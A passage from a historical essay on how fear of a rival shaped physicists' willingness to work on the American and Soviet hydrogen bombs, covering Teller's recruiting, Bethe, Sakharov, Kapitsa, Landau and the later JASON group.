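Gizmodo notes that people have since interpreted the result to suit their own views. About 85% of the voters wanted something other than simply using the bomb in the most effective way, but 87% chose an option that allowed its full use if Japan did not surrender. The most popular choice, a "military demonstration in Japan", was vague, and could have meant an explosion over an empty bay or the destruction of a naval base with everyone in it.

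Daniels asked about the use of the bomb, not whether scientists would go on building it, so his poll measures approval and provides little evidence of willingness. It still gives some idea of how much the two can differ, because 19 of the 150 respondents wanted no military use at all but were still working at the laboratory when they voted. They may have seen little point in resigning, because by July the important work was at Los Alamos and would have continued without them.

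## The hydrogen bomb: recruiting against the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and an American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris over the North Pacific. James Webb, the under secretary of state, told the Cabinet that the country was "in a straight race with the Russians". Unlike the German bomb that American physicists had feared in 1942, the Soviet bomb existed. If fear of a rival is enough to bring reluctant scientists into secret work, it should have done so then.

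Some scientists wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. A hydrogen bomb gets its power from fusion, which joins light nuclei, while an atomic bomb splits heavy ones. Fusion needs temperatures so high that an atomic bomb has to set it off, but designers can keep adding cheap hydrogen fuel, so the explosion has no fixed upper limit. Bethe (1950) estimated in *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb* that a weapon a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb would destroy almost every building within ten miles.

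Los Alamos had been studying the hydrogen bomb since the war, but slowly. By Teller's count, three senior physicists, including himself, had spent a combined eleven months on it from 1947 to 1949. After the Soviet test, the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez went to Washington to argue for a much larger effort. *In any light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the decision based on declassified records, recounts that the two men told Senator Brien McMahon the Soviets might already be ahead. They reasoned that the Soviet Union would struggle to match America's output of atomic bombs, so it had every incentive to get the hydrogen bomb first. Teller wrote to his Los Alamos colleagues that if the Soviets got it first, "our situation will be hopeless".

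None of them had evidence of a Soviet hydrogen bomb project. Like Compton in 1942, they inferred one from the rival's ability and motives. This time the inference was right, since the Soviets had begun work by 1949.

### The committee's advice and Truman's decision

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over nuclear weapons from the Army, asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, what to do. Eight of the committee's nine members met at the end of October 1949 and advised against a crash program, meaning a project given priority for money and people.

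Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, went further and said the country should never build the weapon. They warned that it "might become a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but made their opposition conditional. They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon, and thought American instruments would detect any test that broke the pledge. At a 1954 hearing, a lawyer asked Oppenheimer whether the majority had opposed only a crash program. "No. It opposed the program," he answered, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*.

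The committee gave the bomb a better than even chance of success within five years, so its members were not counting on technical problems to stop it. Rabi expected the government to go ahead whatever the committee advised. According to notes of the discussion, he thought the "only question is who will be willing to join in it".

On 31 January 1950, after a seven-minute meeting with his advisers, President Truman announced that the AEC would continue its work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. A poll taken around that date found 73% of the public in favour and 18% against, but Truman still needed physicists to do the work.

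### Teller's recruiting tour

Teller had started looking for recruits in October, with permission from Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as director of Los Alamos. In his interview for Web of Stories, Teller remembers going to Fermi first. Fermi told him he hoped the bomb would not work, and said everybody, including the Soviets, would be happier if it didn't. He said Teller was welcome to try, but added, "I will not work on it."

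Teller next visited Bethe at Cornell. By Teller's account, Bethe said, "Yes, I will come." While they were talking, Oppenheimer telephoned and invited Bethe to see him, and Teller went too. Oppenheimer did not openly take a strong position, but he told them Conant had vowed that the bomb would be built only over his dead body.

Bethe remembered less enthusiasm. In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb*, an essay he wrote in 1954 that stayed secret for about 26 years, he says he had "the greatest misgivings" when Teller first asked him (Bethe, 1982). A letter from the time gives Teller's version some support. On 21 October Oppenheimer told Conant that Bethe was seriously considering returning to Los Alamos full-time.

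Soon afterwards Bethe had a long talk with his friend and fellow physicist Victor Weisskopf about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. They agreed that even if America won, the world afterwards would not be one they wanted to preserve. Bethe seems to have had a similar conversation with George Placzek, a Czech physicist. All three were so agitated that Placzek and Weisskopf went home in each other's coats and Bethe missed his plane. He decided not to join. His friends had made him think about what winning would involve, though he had learned nothing new about the Soviet Union in those days.

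In February 1950 Bethe wrote to Bradbury that developing the bomb was "morally wrong and unwise for our national security". He added that he might change his mind if war broke out.

In March, Teller took his appeal to the wider profession with an article called "Back to the Laboratories". He wrote that physicists had been "on a honeymoon with mesons", a fashionable kind of subatomic particle, and that the holiday was over. He also told them that the American people and their representatives, not scientists, should decide whether to build the bomb. He meant this to relieve physicists of the moral question, but many of them thought it was theirs to answer.

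Bradbury's messages later that month show that the appeal had achieved little. Feynman was "pretty definitely 'no'". Julian Schwinger, a leading theorist at Harvard, wouldn't come "as things stand now". Bradbury blamed the lack of enthusiasm among Oppenheimer, Bethe, Weisskopf and the people they influenced, and hoped Conant might tell Schwinger it was appropriate to consider the job.

Bradbury also thought he was losing recruits because of secrecy. Newspapers had been discussing the hydrogen bomb since November, so recruiters could mention the weapon and the enemy, which they often couldn't do during the war. But they couldn't explain that the project was in trouble and needed theorists more than engineers. Bradbury told the AEC that an official statement saying so would do more good than harm.

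### Who stayed away

Kirtley Mather, a Harvard geologist, made the clearest comparison with the war less than three weeks after Truman's announcement. According to Mather (1950), certain scientists with grave reservations about the atomic bomb had worked on it only because Germany might build one first. They did "not now feel themselves under any such compunction with respect to Soviet Russia". The AEC was finding it "extremely difficult" to mobilise the scientists it needed, few men were leaving their jobs for the work, and universities weren't taking it on.

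Mather was describing other people's motives, and he was not a nuclear physicist. But he had no obvious reason to flatter those who refused, since he thought scientists would gain nothing by playing politics while Russian scientists prepared to destroy the country. If he was right, some scientists who had accepted the appeal to work against Germany refused much the same appeal to work against the Soviet Union.

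Kenneth Ford joined the project as a Princeton graduate student. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Kenneth Ford*, he says that the threat galvanised researchers in the 1940s but not in the 1950s, when "only a tiny minority signed up" despite the best efforts of Teller and John Wheeler. Writing for the Society of Physics Students, he recalls that opinion was more divided than in wartime and that most physicists who were asked declined.

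Older physicists had other reasons to stay where they were. Bethe writes that after 1945 they felt, like the soldiers, that they had done their duty and deserved to return to pure science. They also felt responsible for teaching, because the war had shown how few competent scientists the country had. By 1950 they had their own laboratories and students, which many had lacked in 1943.

Ford, a graduate student, had less to give up. When he asked Wheeler to supervise his doctorate, Wheeler said he was about to leave for Los Alamos and invited Ford along. Ford accepted largely because he thought the work would be "fun" and would let him talk to senior physicists every day, according to a review of his memoir on the website Fourmilab (2015). Physics World notes that Wheeler and Teller, who persuaded him, felt the Cold War rivalry keenly. They seem to have been more afraid of the Soviet Union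 than Ford was.

The staff at Los Alamos were keen on the bomb, and when Bethe visited around 1 April 1950 to defend the advisory committee, he met "almost universal hostility". The laboratory's Theoretical Division grew from 22 scientists to 35 that year. Bethe had a reason to stress the laboratory's enthusiasm, because he was rebutting a charge that it had dragged its feet, but the figures came from Bradbury. Bethe credits the growth to the graduate schools, which had been training physicists in large numbers since the war. Recruiters could find young scientists but had much less success with the established theorists they most wanted.

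### Wheeler and Project Matterhorn

Wheeler was an established theorist who did join. He was on sabbatical in Europe when the AEC asked him, and he remembered not wanting to go. Over breakfast in Copenhagen, he told Niels Bohr about his doubts. After Bohr asked whether he imagined for one moment that Europe would be free of Soviet control without the bomb, Wheeler left for Los Alamos.

In *John Wheeler’s H-bomb blues*, Wellerstein (2019) writes instead that Wheeler "quickly volunteered" after the Soviet test. If Wheeler remembered accurately, he is the best example from this period of the Soviet threat changing a reluctant physicist's mind. But Bohr was talking about the protection that existing atomic bombs gave Europe, which is not quite an argument for racing to build the next weapon.

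After about eight months at Los Alamos, Wheeler was dismayed by how few theorists had followed him. He told Lawrence that since the men would not come to the work, he would "take the work to the men". He had told the head of Princeton's physics department that graduate students would have to do part of their training on war projects anyway, and that this one offered an unusually wide range of ideas. The AEC gave Princeton a contract, and the project became Matterhorn B, B for bomb.

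Wheeler then wrote to or telephoned 120 prominent theoretical physicists around the country to ask for help. According to Physics and History's *The New Super* (2020), only one responded, the Berkeley astrophysicist Louis Henyey. For the rest of his staff, Wheeler turned to physicists who had not yet established themselves, including Ford. A few well-known scientists also helped. The mathematician John von Neumann and the astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer took part from Princeton, and Rabi, who had called the bomb evil in 1949, became a consultant.

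Wheeler most wanted to recruit Feynman, his former student. In March 1951 he wrote to Feynman that there was at least a 40% chance of war by September. He called the shortage of people to work on basic designs "terrifying" and said Feynman would make more difference at Princeton than anywhere else in the country. Feynman, who had planned a year in Brazil, declined.

### The Korean War and a design that worked

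By then a war had already begun in Korea, though it was not the war Wheeler feared. Fighting broke out in late June 1950, Truman sent ground troops within days, and a large Chinese army joined five months later. Galison and Bernstein say that these events and fear of the Soviets led Bethe and other holdouts to agree reluctantly to act as consultants. Because of the war, open opposition to the bomb also began to disappear.

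The Korean War had a limited effect on recruitment. Wheeler approached the 120 theorists after the Princeton contract, when the war was more than six months old and going badly. The war may have persuaded some physicists to give part-time advice instead of refusing, but it did not persuade large numbers of prominent physicists to leave their universities.

Bethe, who was worried about a race, began advising the project in the summer of 1950. In his 1954 *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he said that his "main motive" was the hope of proving a fusion bomb impossible. A convincing proof would have applied equally to the Soviet Union, and he thought nothing could have made the United States safer.

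The biography *Hans A. Bethe*, published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that Bethe joined when the Korean War broke out, but also quotes him giving the same motive, that he hoped the work would fail. Both explanations could be true. He had said in February that war might change his mind, so Korea could explain why he went that summer, and his hope of a negative result could explain how he justified it to himself. He gave this motive while testifying in defence of Oppenheimer, whom the government suspected of obstructing the bomb. That made it an awkward admission, and so easier to believe.

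For a while the results encouraged him. Stanislaw Ulam, who had returned to Los Alamos in 1946, checked Teller's old calculations and found that the bomb would need an enormous amount of tritium, a rare and expensive form of hydrogen. That summer he and Fermi found further problems. Bethe wrote in a secret 1952 history that nearly every important assumption about the design had proved wrong within months of Truman's decision (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

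More recruits would have made little difference at this stage. Bethe testified that until early 1951 the project had no sound direction for extra people to work in. Physicists who stayed at their universities in 1950 may not have delayed the project, although secrecy kept most of them from knowing this.

Between January and April 1951, Teller and Ulam found a more promising design for the hydrogen bomb. Earlier designs relied on an atomic bomb to heat the hydrogen fuel until it started to fuse. The new design would use the atomic bomb's x-rays, which weapon designers had previously thought useless, to squeeze the fuel to a very high density before heating it. By June everyone in the Theoretical Division was talking about the idea, and in November 1952 the United States tested a device based on it, which exploded with the force of more than 10 million tons of TNT.

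The new design ended Bethe's hope of proving the bomb impossible. He testified that once such weapons looked feasible, he felt the United States should have them first and as soon as possible. The laboratory's biography quotes him as saying that if Americans could build one, he had to fear that the Russians "could and would do it, too". As in 1942, he committed himself only when he believed the weapon could be built.

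Bethe's essay makes the Soviet danger sound much less urgent than his testimony from the same year does. In the testimony he wanted America to be first, but in the essay he wrote that if the Russians alone had developed the bomb, the American position "would not be untenable". The two views are compatible, since a person can want to win a race without thinking that losing would be fatal.

Accounts also differ on when Bethe joined. Galison and Bernstein say in one passage that he agreed to advise after the Korean War began, and in another that he started around the time of the new design. Bethe consistently says he joined in the summer of 1950. The most likely explanation is that he advised part-time at first and committed himself fully once he knew that the bomb would work.

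The Korean War and the new design came so close together that their effects on individual scientists are hard to separate. But Galison and Bernstein call the design the turning point for most of them. It also won over Oppenheimer, whose explanation had little to do with the Soviet Union. He told the 1954 hearing that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards.

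### Scientists who changed sides

Many of the leading scientists changed their minds more than once. The four listed below who opposed the bomb in September 1945 did so together, as members of a government panel:

| Scientist | September 1945 | October 1949 to January 1950 | After Truman's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Bethe | No recorded objection | Considered joining, then refused | Advised from summer 1950 and committed himself after the new design |
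| Enrico Fermi | Against | Against, provided other countries also held back | Worked on the calculations |
| J. Robert Oppenheimer | Against | Against in all circumstances | Sceptical until the new design, then supported it |
| Ernest Lawrence | Against | For | For |
| Arthur Compton | Against | For, having changed his mind in 1947 or 1948 | For |

Compton wrote for the panel in 1945 that its members would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won with a hydrogen bomb. Within three years, growing hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union had convinced him that America should have the bomb first. His change of mind is good evidence that a rival can change what a scientist approves of, though he was calling for a programme and not offering to design the bomb himself.

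Scientists reacted to the Soviet test in opposite ways. Lawrence had paid little attention to the Super before the test and campaigned for it afterwards. Oppenheimer and Conant had uneasily supported slow research on it since 1947, but turned against it when others demanded a crash program. Lawrence thought the Soviet bomb proved that America had to move faster, while the committee hoped that American restraint could still prevent a race for the next weapon.

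### The FBI and the reluctant physicists

The day after announcing his decision, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and attended a 1946 conference there on the Super, had been spying for the Soviet Union. Lewis Strauss, an AEC commissioner who had campaigned for the bomb, telephoned J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI. Hoover noted that Strauss expected the case to make other physicists "very careful of what they say publicly".

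Schneir and Schneir's 1983 article *The G-Men and the H-Bomb*, based on FBI files, describes how officials also hoped to use the Fuchs case for recruitment. In March 1950 Strauss proposed showing Bethe part of Fuchs's technical confession to "straighten Bethe out". Hoover, who thought Bethe was "basically bad", had no objection but doubted it would work. Senator McMahon suggested to the AEC that publishing the Fuchs documents might "influence the needed people to make available their services". The government never published the confession.

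Meanwhile the FBI was investigating many of the scientists the project wanted. According to an espionage report on Weisskopf, Los Alamos had tried to persuade him to return, but he would not take part while weapons were the main goal. In July 1950, agents searched the home of Alfred Sarant, an acquaintance of the accused spy Julius Rosenberg, and found a baby book listing a silver gift from Bethe. Bethe had given the gift to thank Sarant's father-in-law, a lawyer who had once helped him. In a message about Bethe, the FBI mentioned that he had recently spoken against using the hydrogen bomb. When agents interviewed him, he said nobody had ever approached him about espionage.

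This happened the same summer Bethe began advising the project. Schneir and Schneir think the investigations may explain why physicists stopped resisting, but their evidence is circumstantial, and they found no physicist who said he joined because of the FBI. Supporting the bomb didn't protect anyone from suspicion, since the Bureau described both Teller and Alvarez as an "excellent suspect". Physicists could also still refuse. Feynman turned down the work, despite his own FBI file, and later won a Nobel Prize.

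The files are better evidence that the government discouraged scientists from speaking out. Truman had already barred government employees and scientific advisers from discussing the bomb in public, and in March 1950 the AEC temporarily extended its own ban to unclassified technical matters. In 1954 even Oppenheimer lost his security clearance, after a hearing in which his opposition to the bomb was a central issue. The shortage of public objections after 1950 is therefore weak evidence of how many physicists had become willing to do the work.

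### What the refusers denied

Bradbury's messages do not give Feynman and Schwinger's reasons for refusing, but Bethe published his own in an April 1950 article, where he accepted two of the four premises of the race argument. He assumed that the Soviets would try to build a hydrogen bomb, and said they would presumably succeed because they were obviously competent. He added that America's public decision might have led them to start, or to work harder if they already had.

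Bethe denied that the United States would gain much by building the hydrogen bomb first. The chemist Harold Urey had warned that a Soviet Union with the only hydrogen bombs might order America to surrender. Bethe replied that America would not accept such an ultimatum and would not need to, because enough aircraft and atomic bombs would survive an attack to devastate the Soviet Union in return. He expected both countries to have the weapon eventually. The United States would then be more vulnerable than before, because it had more large cities than the Soviet Union and many of them were near the sea. The advisory committee's majority also thought that atomic bombs were enough to answer a Soviet attack.

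In the calculation from the first section, Bethe was disputing G, the amount by which the world improves if the home government wins. He argued that a war fought with hydrogen bombs would destroy the liberties it was supposed to defend, whoever won. G is closely tied to the premise that the government can be trusted with the result, but Bethe did not think American leaders were especially dangerous and refused to believe they would start a preventive war.

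This explains why Strauss's plan for Fuchs's confession was unlikely to persuade Bethe. He already believed the Soviets could build the bomb, and proof that they had stolen American secrets would only support that belief. The same point helps explain why the Soviet Union was a less effective recruiting argument than Nazi Germany, even though the Soviet Union, unlike Nazi Germany, had an atomic bomb. Rotblat had wanted a deterrent that Britain lacked, but by 1950 the United States already had one.

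Bethe accepted one reason for building the hydrogen bomb: to deter the Soviets from using theirs. That reason did not persuade him to help build it as long as he could hope that nobody would ever have such a weapon. The new design ended that hope, and he joined the project, though he never decided that he had been wrong about what the bomb would do.

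## The Soviet bomb: the same fear under compulsion

In October 1941 an agent in London passed the Soviet government a British report concluding that scientists could build an atomic bomb in two or three years. The government took no action. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb* (2008), the standard history of the programme, gives this account in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

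Stalin ordered a small atomic project in September 1942, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov reluctantly took charge of it. Kurchatov had been protecting submarines against mines. He wanted to keep helping the war effort and doubted that a bomb could be ready in time. The Soviet Union was already fighting for its existence, but a weapon that was years away could not help it against the German army.

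In September 1944 Kurchatov complained to Beria that the uranium work was "completely unsatisfactory". He asked for an effort that matched the country's importance in world culture, appealing to prestige more than to fear. Even in May 1945 he and Beria requested only 400 more people for his laboratory, including support staff. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Soviet leaders were by then well informed about the Manhattan Project but felt no urgency.

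Soviet leaders had known for years that the Americans were trying to build a bomb, but they hurried to build their own only after Hiroshima. As in America in 1942, new confidence that the weapon would work coincided with new fear of the rival. Two weeks after Hiroshima, on 20 August 1945, Stalin set up a Special Committee under Beria and made the bomb the state's highest priority. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million people in the country. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, most of them in uranium mining or construction.

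### What the scientists feared

Stalin did not expect the United States to attack soon. Holloway says Stalin foresaw another great war in twenty or thirty years, and in the meantime was determined not to let the Americans intimidate him. Scientists who later explained why they had worked on the bomb said they believed their country needed it to deter the United States, and that the world would be safer if more than one power had nuclear weapons.

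Soviet physicists had better grounds for fear than the Americans who had worried about Germany, since the United States had the bomb and had used it twice. Rotblat's wartime argument for a deterrent also applied fully to them, because their country had none until August 1949. Bethe, by contrast, could reply in 1950 that the United States already had one. Hiroshima also eased Soviet scientists' consciences, because they felt that the real responsibility lay with the Americans, who had built the weapon first and used it. Holloway finds no sign among them, before a test in 1955, of the moral alarm that Oppenheimer's committee had expressed in 1949.

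### Sakharov's reasons

Andrei Sakharov was a junior researcher at the Lebedev Physics Institute in Moscow when the government began recruiting for the bomb. In his *Memoirs*, which the website sakharov.space quotes in *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb*, he says he turned down two attempts to lure him away, in 1946 and 1947, because he wanted to stay at the frontiers of theoretical physics. In June 1948 the authorities put him in a group under his teacher, Igor Tamm, to work on a hydrogen bomb, and this time, he writes, "nobody bothered to ask my consent".

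The Americans had the bomb in 1946 as well as in 1948, so fear of it had not been enough to make Sakharov volunteer. But he did far more than he had to. Within about two months he proposed a new design, the "layer cake", which the Soviet Union tested in 1953. In passages collected in the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he says he had no real choice about joining, but that the energy he brought to the task was his own. He enjoyed the physics, but says he could easily have found another problem to amuse him. His main reason was an "inner certainty that this work was indispensable".

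He had said much the same in an autobiographical note from the early 1970s, which The New York Review of Books published. He wrote that he had "no doubts" that a Soviet superweapon was vital for his country and for the world balance of power. One reason to believe him is that he was a dissident by then and could easily have told Western readers that he had worked under duress.

Sakharov's certainty about the bomb may have been partly a result of working on it. Trying to explain why he mourned Stalin in 1953 despite knowing about many of his crimes, he writes that he had already given so much to the cause that he was "creating an illusory world to justify myself". He was talking about his faith in Stalin and the Soviet state, but his faith in the bomb could have grown in the same way. If so, he might not have felt it so strongly if the authorities had left him at his institute. The London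 Review of Books' *Patriotic Work*, a review of the *Memoirs*, also gives more weight to the science than he did, describing him as "blindly and obsessively absorbed" in it.

His doubts began with the tests. From 1957 he felt responsible for the people whom fallout would harm, and he calculated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere meant thousands of unknown victims. In 1961 he warned the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that new tests would restart the arms race. Khrushchev told him to leave foreign policy to the specialists, over dinner and in front of his colleagues. In 1962 he tried for weeks to stop a powerful test that he considered technically useless, but failed.

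Sakharov kept designing weapons in these years. After the test of an enormous bomb in 1961, he worried that there was no good way to deliver it and suggested a giant torpedo to destroy ports. He recalls in the American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker* that he described the idea to a rear admiral, who was disgusted by such mass killing, and that he felt ashamed. In 1968 he published an essay abroad calling for the socialist and capitalist systems to move closer together, and the government took him off secret work.

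Sakharov never renounced what he had done. He still thought that the balance of terror might have helped to prevent a third world war, but added, "I am not at all sure of this". His view of the Soviet state changed more. He first saw it as a model for the world, then as much like any other state, and finally compared it to a cancer cell. He had lost one of the four premises of the race argument, trust in the government that would have the weapon.

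### Kapitsa's quarrel with Beria

For decades people in the West believed that Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the two scientists on Beria's committee, had refused to build the bomb on principle. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Dr. Kapitsa, Famed Jewish Scientist, Reported Now Free in Russia* repeated a New York Times report that he had fallen from favour after refusing to work on nuclear weapons. Kapitsa published nothing to correct the story, and historians could not check it until his letters appeared in Moscow in 1989.

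Kapitsa had worked in Cambridge for thirteen years before the Soviet authorities stopped him from returning in 1934. On 3 October 1945 he wrote to Stalin that men like Beria should learn to respect scientists, and asked to leave the bomb project. He asked again on 25 November, writing that Beria had the conductor's baton but that a conductor should also understand the score. He wanted scientists to countersign administrators' orders, and he thought there was a quicker and cheaper way to build a bomb than copying the Americans.

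Holloway, reviewing the letters in The New York Review of Books, concludes that Kapitsa objected only to Beria's management and the policy of imitation, not to a Soviet bomb. In *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, Kozhevnikov (1991) goes further and suggests that Kapitsa's threats to resign were a bid to run the project himself. Kapitsa complained of being responsible for everything with "no power to do things my way", which sounds more like an ambitious manager than a pacifist. He later worked on energy beams for missile defence and tried to interest politicians in their military value.

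Stalin released him in December. Beria asked for permission to arrest him, and Stalin refused, but a hostile commission condemned Kapitsa's method of making oxygen for industry, and in August 1946 he lost his institute. He also lost his Moscow home, which stood on the institute's grounds, and he did his research at his country house until after Stalin's death. Meanwhile, to discredit him, Beria spread the rumour that Kapitsa was unpatriotic and didn't want to work on the bomb. Western admirers repeated the story to his credit, but it was probably false.

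### Landau, the "educated slave"

The theoretical physicist Lev Landau is a better example of an unwilling scientist. The secret police arrested him in 1938 and held him for a year, until Kapitsa vouched for him. Much of the evidence about his later views comes from a KGB report of December 1957, which was based on informers and hidden microphones. An unverified translation of the report appears in the Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017).

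In 1952, according to the report, Landau was determined to do as little weapons work as possible. He said a reasonable person should stay as far from it as he could, but had to make every refusal "very carefully". In January 1953, during Stalin's last months, he told a friend that he would do only pure science if it weren't for "Clause 5", the entry in his papers that identified him as a Jew. Secret projects gave him "some influence". He said he had been reduced to "an educated slave" and didn't care whether Soviet physics ranked first or tenth.

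A warning about America would have had no effect on Landau, because he thought his own government was the danger. An informer reported in 1948 that he considered the United States the most benevolent country, and in 1956 hidden microphones recorded him saying that there would be no war if the Soviet system collapsed.

The KGB compiled the report for a Communist Party official, partly to show why Landau should not travel abroad, so its officers had a reason to pick his most disloyal remarks. He may also have exaggerated his idleness to friends. *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2008), a study of the project's archives, finds that he made important contributions to reactor theory and to the calculations for the first atomic and hydrogen bombs. The government got valuable work from a man who did not believe in it, so even excellent results are poor evidence that a scientist took part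 willingly.

### Rewards and punishments

The leading weapons scientists lived very well. In 1950 Sakharov moved to the closed city at Sarov, about 500 kilometres from Moscow, where he had an enormous salary by Soviet standards and half of a comfortable cottage. After the 1953 test the state gave him a large cash prize, a car and a country house, and the Academy of Sciences made him its youngest full member at 32. The state even rewarded scientists from defeated Germany. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, ran uranium production for the reactors and became a Hero of Socialist Labour, the highest civilian honour.

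Barbed wire surrounded Sarov, and prisoners had built its roads, laboratories and houses. Every morning until 1953, lines of prisoners walked past Sakharov's curtained windows, followed by guard dogs. A scientist who fell out with the authorities might also have to do research as a prisoner. The Soviet state ran institutes staffed by convicted engineers and scientists, and while Landau was in jail, Kapitsa had asked that he be allowed to work there.

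Beria's men watched the scientists at each nuclear plant. One of them told Yulii Khariton, the head of the weapons laboratory, that he received many letters denouncing Khariton but believed none of them. According to a story among the physicists, Beria had a list of the punishments they would receive if the first bomb failed, from prison terms to execution, and used the same list to hand out medals after it succeeded. Nobody has found such a list and Holloway doubts that it existed, but he thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position. Fear of punishment gave them a reason to make the bomb work, whatever they thought about America.

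Being useful also protected people, and for someone like Landau, secret work could be the safest option. When a party group criticised the physicist Lev Altshuler for defending genetics, Khariton told Beria that he needed Altshuler, and Beria left him alone. Sakharov refused to join the Communist Party in 1948, told a secret-police general that mass arrests had been wrong, and kept his job.

### Who was willing?

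Most of these scientists are hard to classify as willing or unwilling, because it is unclear how free they were to refuse. Holloway says that people could decline in private, but that explaining their reasons in public would have been dangerous. Sakharov's early refusals fit that account. But when Beria himself asked in 1949 for Sakharov to move to the weapons laboratory, Sakharov could not refuse. The risk of refusing depended on who was asking and how badly they wanted the person, and historians rarely know either.

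Each kind of record has a different weakness. Kapitsa wrote his letters at the time, but he wrote them to influence Stalin and filled them with flattery. Landau's remarks at home were not meant for the state, but the KGB chose which ones to report. Sakharov could write freely in his *Memoirs*, but by then he was a world-famous opponent of the government he had armed. Many of the recollections Holloway collected also date from the late 1980s or later. Because these sources have different biases, a point on which they agree is more reliable than one found in a single source.

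Stalin's death in March 1953 offers something close to a test, because refusing became less dangerous while the American threat remained. In 1955 a minister invited Landau back to secret work, and he politely talked his way out of it. Sakharov stayed for fifteen years after Stalin's death, even though a minister told him "We're not holding you by the throat" when he threatened to resign over the 1962 test.

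This supports what each man said about himself. The comparison is imperfect because Landau also wanted permission to travel, which secret work made harder to get, and Sakharov also had honours and his own inventions to keep him there. But it is better evidence of willingness than anything either man did while Stalin was alive.

### The mirror image

Sakharov wrote that in the 1940s and 1950s his position was "practically a mirror image" of Edward Teller's, with the USSR in place of the USA, and peace and national security in place of defence against communism. In 1948 Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence an account of the 1946 Los Alamos conference on the hydrogen bomb. The American effort was barely moving, by Teller's own account, but the Soviet government responded by assigning two groups to the problem, including the one that Sakharov had to join.

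In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, but Beria was busy with the atomic bomb and did nothing. After Truman's announcement, Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of February 1950. In his covering letter, Beria argued that the enemy would have a powerful new weapon and that the Soviet Union needed one as well. Truman had been responding to the Soviet atomic test, which resulted from the crash program that followed Hiroshima.

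Holloway sees a strong "mimetic quality" in this history, but restraint by one side would not necessarily have stopped the other. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Truman had spoken to him openly about the American one. Not every American advance provoked a Soviet reaction, either. Soviet leaders paid little attention to the American hydrogen test of November 1952 because they didn't know how powerful it had been.

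Still, the race argument rests on the assumption that the chance of a rival trying to build the bomb depends only on the rival, and here each side was making the other more likely to try. When Beria wrote his letter, the Americans had no workable design and few physicists willing to look for one. The physicists who answered Teller's appeal to stay ahead of the Soviet Union helped make Beria's warning come true.

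## From Sputnik to the boycott of missile-defence research

The Soviet Union remained the main rival of the United States until 1991, but American scientists' willingness to do secret work against it rose and fell. Their willingness rose after October 1957, when the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The rocket that launched it could also carry a nuclear warhead to America.

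John Wheeler, who had found few theorists for the hydrogen bomb, tried again to recruit scientists after Sputnik. In the interview *John Wheeler* (Aaserud, 1988), he says that two Princeton colleagues, the physicist Eugene Wigner and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, urged him to respond to the launch. In December 1957 he proposed a permanent civilian laboratory for defence research, much larger than Los Alamos. The government began with a trial, a 1958 summer study called Project 137. For three weeks, 22 scientists listened to military briefings on secret problems and worked on their own ideas. Wheeler then presented their 22 proposals to the secretary of defense. One was to signal to submarines through buried wires.

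Officials then offered to back the laboratory if Wheeler, Wigner and Morgenstern would give it a combined ten days a week. Morgenstern offered to work full-time for a year and Wigner offered a day a week. Few physicists took the Soviet threat more seriously than Wheeler, but he refused in March 1959. He had already given up years of his own research for two bomb projects, and he thought his group's work on gravity would fall apart if he did it only in his spare time. He found the decision so painful that he almost wished a car would run him over so he wouldn't have to make it. The laboratory was never built.

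JASON, a group of academic physicists founded in December 1959 to advise the US defence department, asked for much less. Its members kept their university posts and spent six to eight weeks each summer on mostly classified studies, according to Dyson, Gomer and colleagues. About 80% of those invited joined, according to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022), whereas Wheeler had persuaded only one of the 120 theorists he approached eight years earlier. The Palladium article also reports that seven of JASON's first members, roughly a third, later won Nobel Prizes.

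The founders invited their friends, so the 80% is not a fair measure of the profession. Sputnik had also made the Soviet Union look more dangerous than it did in 1951. SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, an archival history, says that the government wanted to counter the Soviet threat and keep access to the kind of talent that had built the atomic bomb. But a retrospective in Physics Today stresses that summer studies let scientists work on urgent defence problems without giving up their academic independence. A physicist moderately worried about the Soviet Union could accept summer work on those terms and still turn down a job at Los Alamos.

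### Vietnam and the research stoppage

JASON's members were soon working on a different war, in Vietnam. In 1966 some of them proposed a barrier of electronic sensors to detect men and supplies moving from the North to the South. When their role became public, other scientists condemned them. *Science Against the People*, a hostile 1972 pamphlet republished by Parallel Narratives, describes an audience in Paris asking Murray Gell-Mann, who had come to lecture on elementary particles, about his Pentagon work. He replied, "I am not free to answer." At a symposium in Trieste, 300 people denounced five physicists, including Wheeler and Wigner, as war criminals. Wigner said he took the accusations as compliments.

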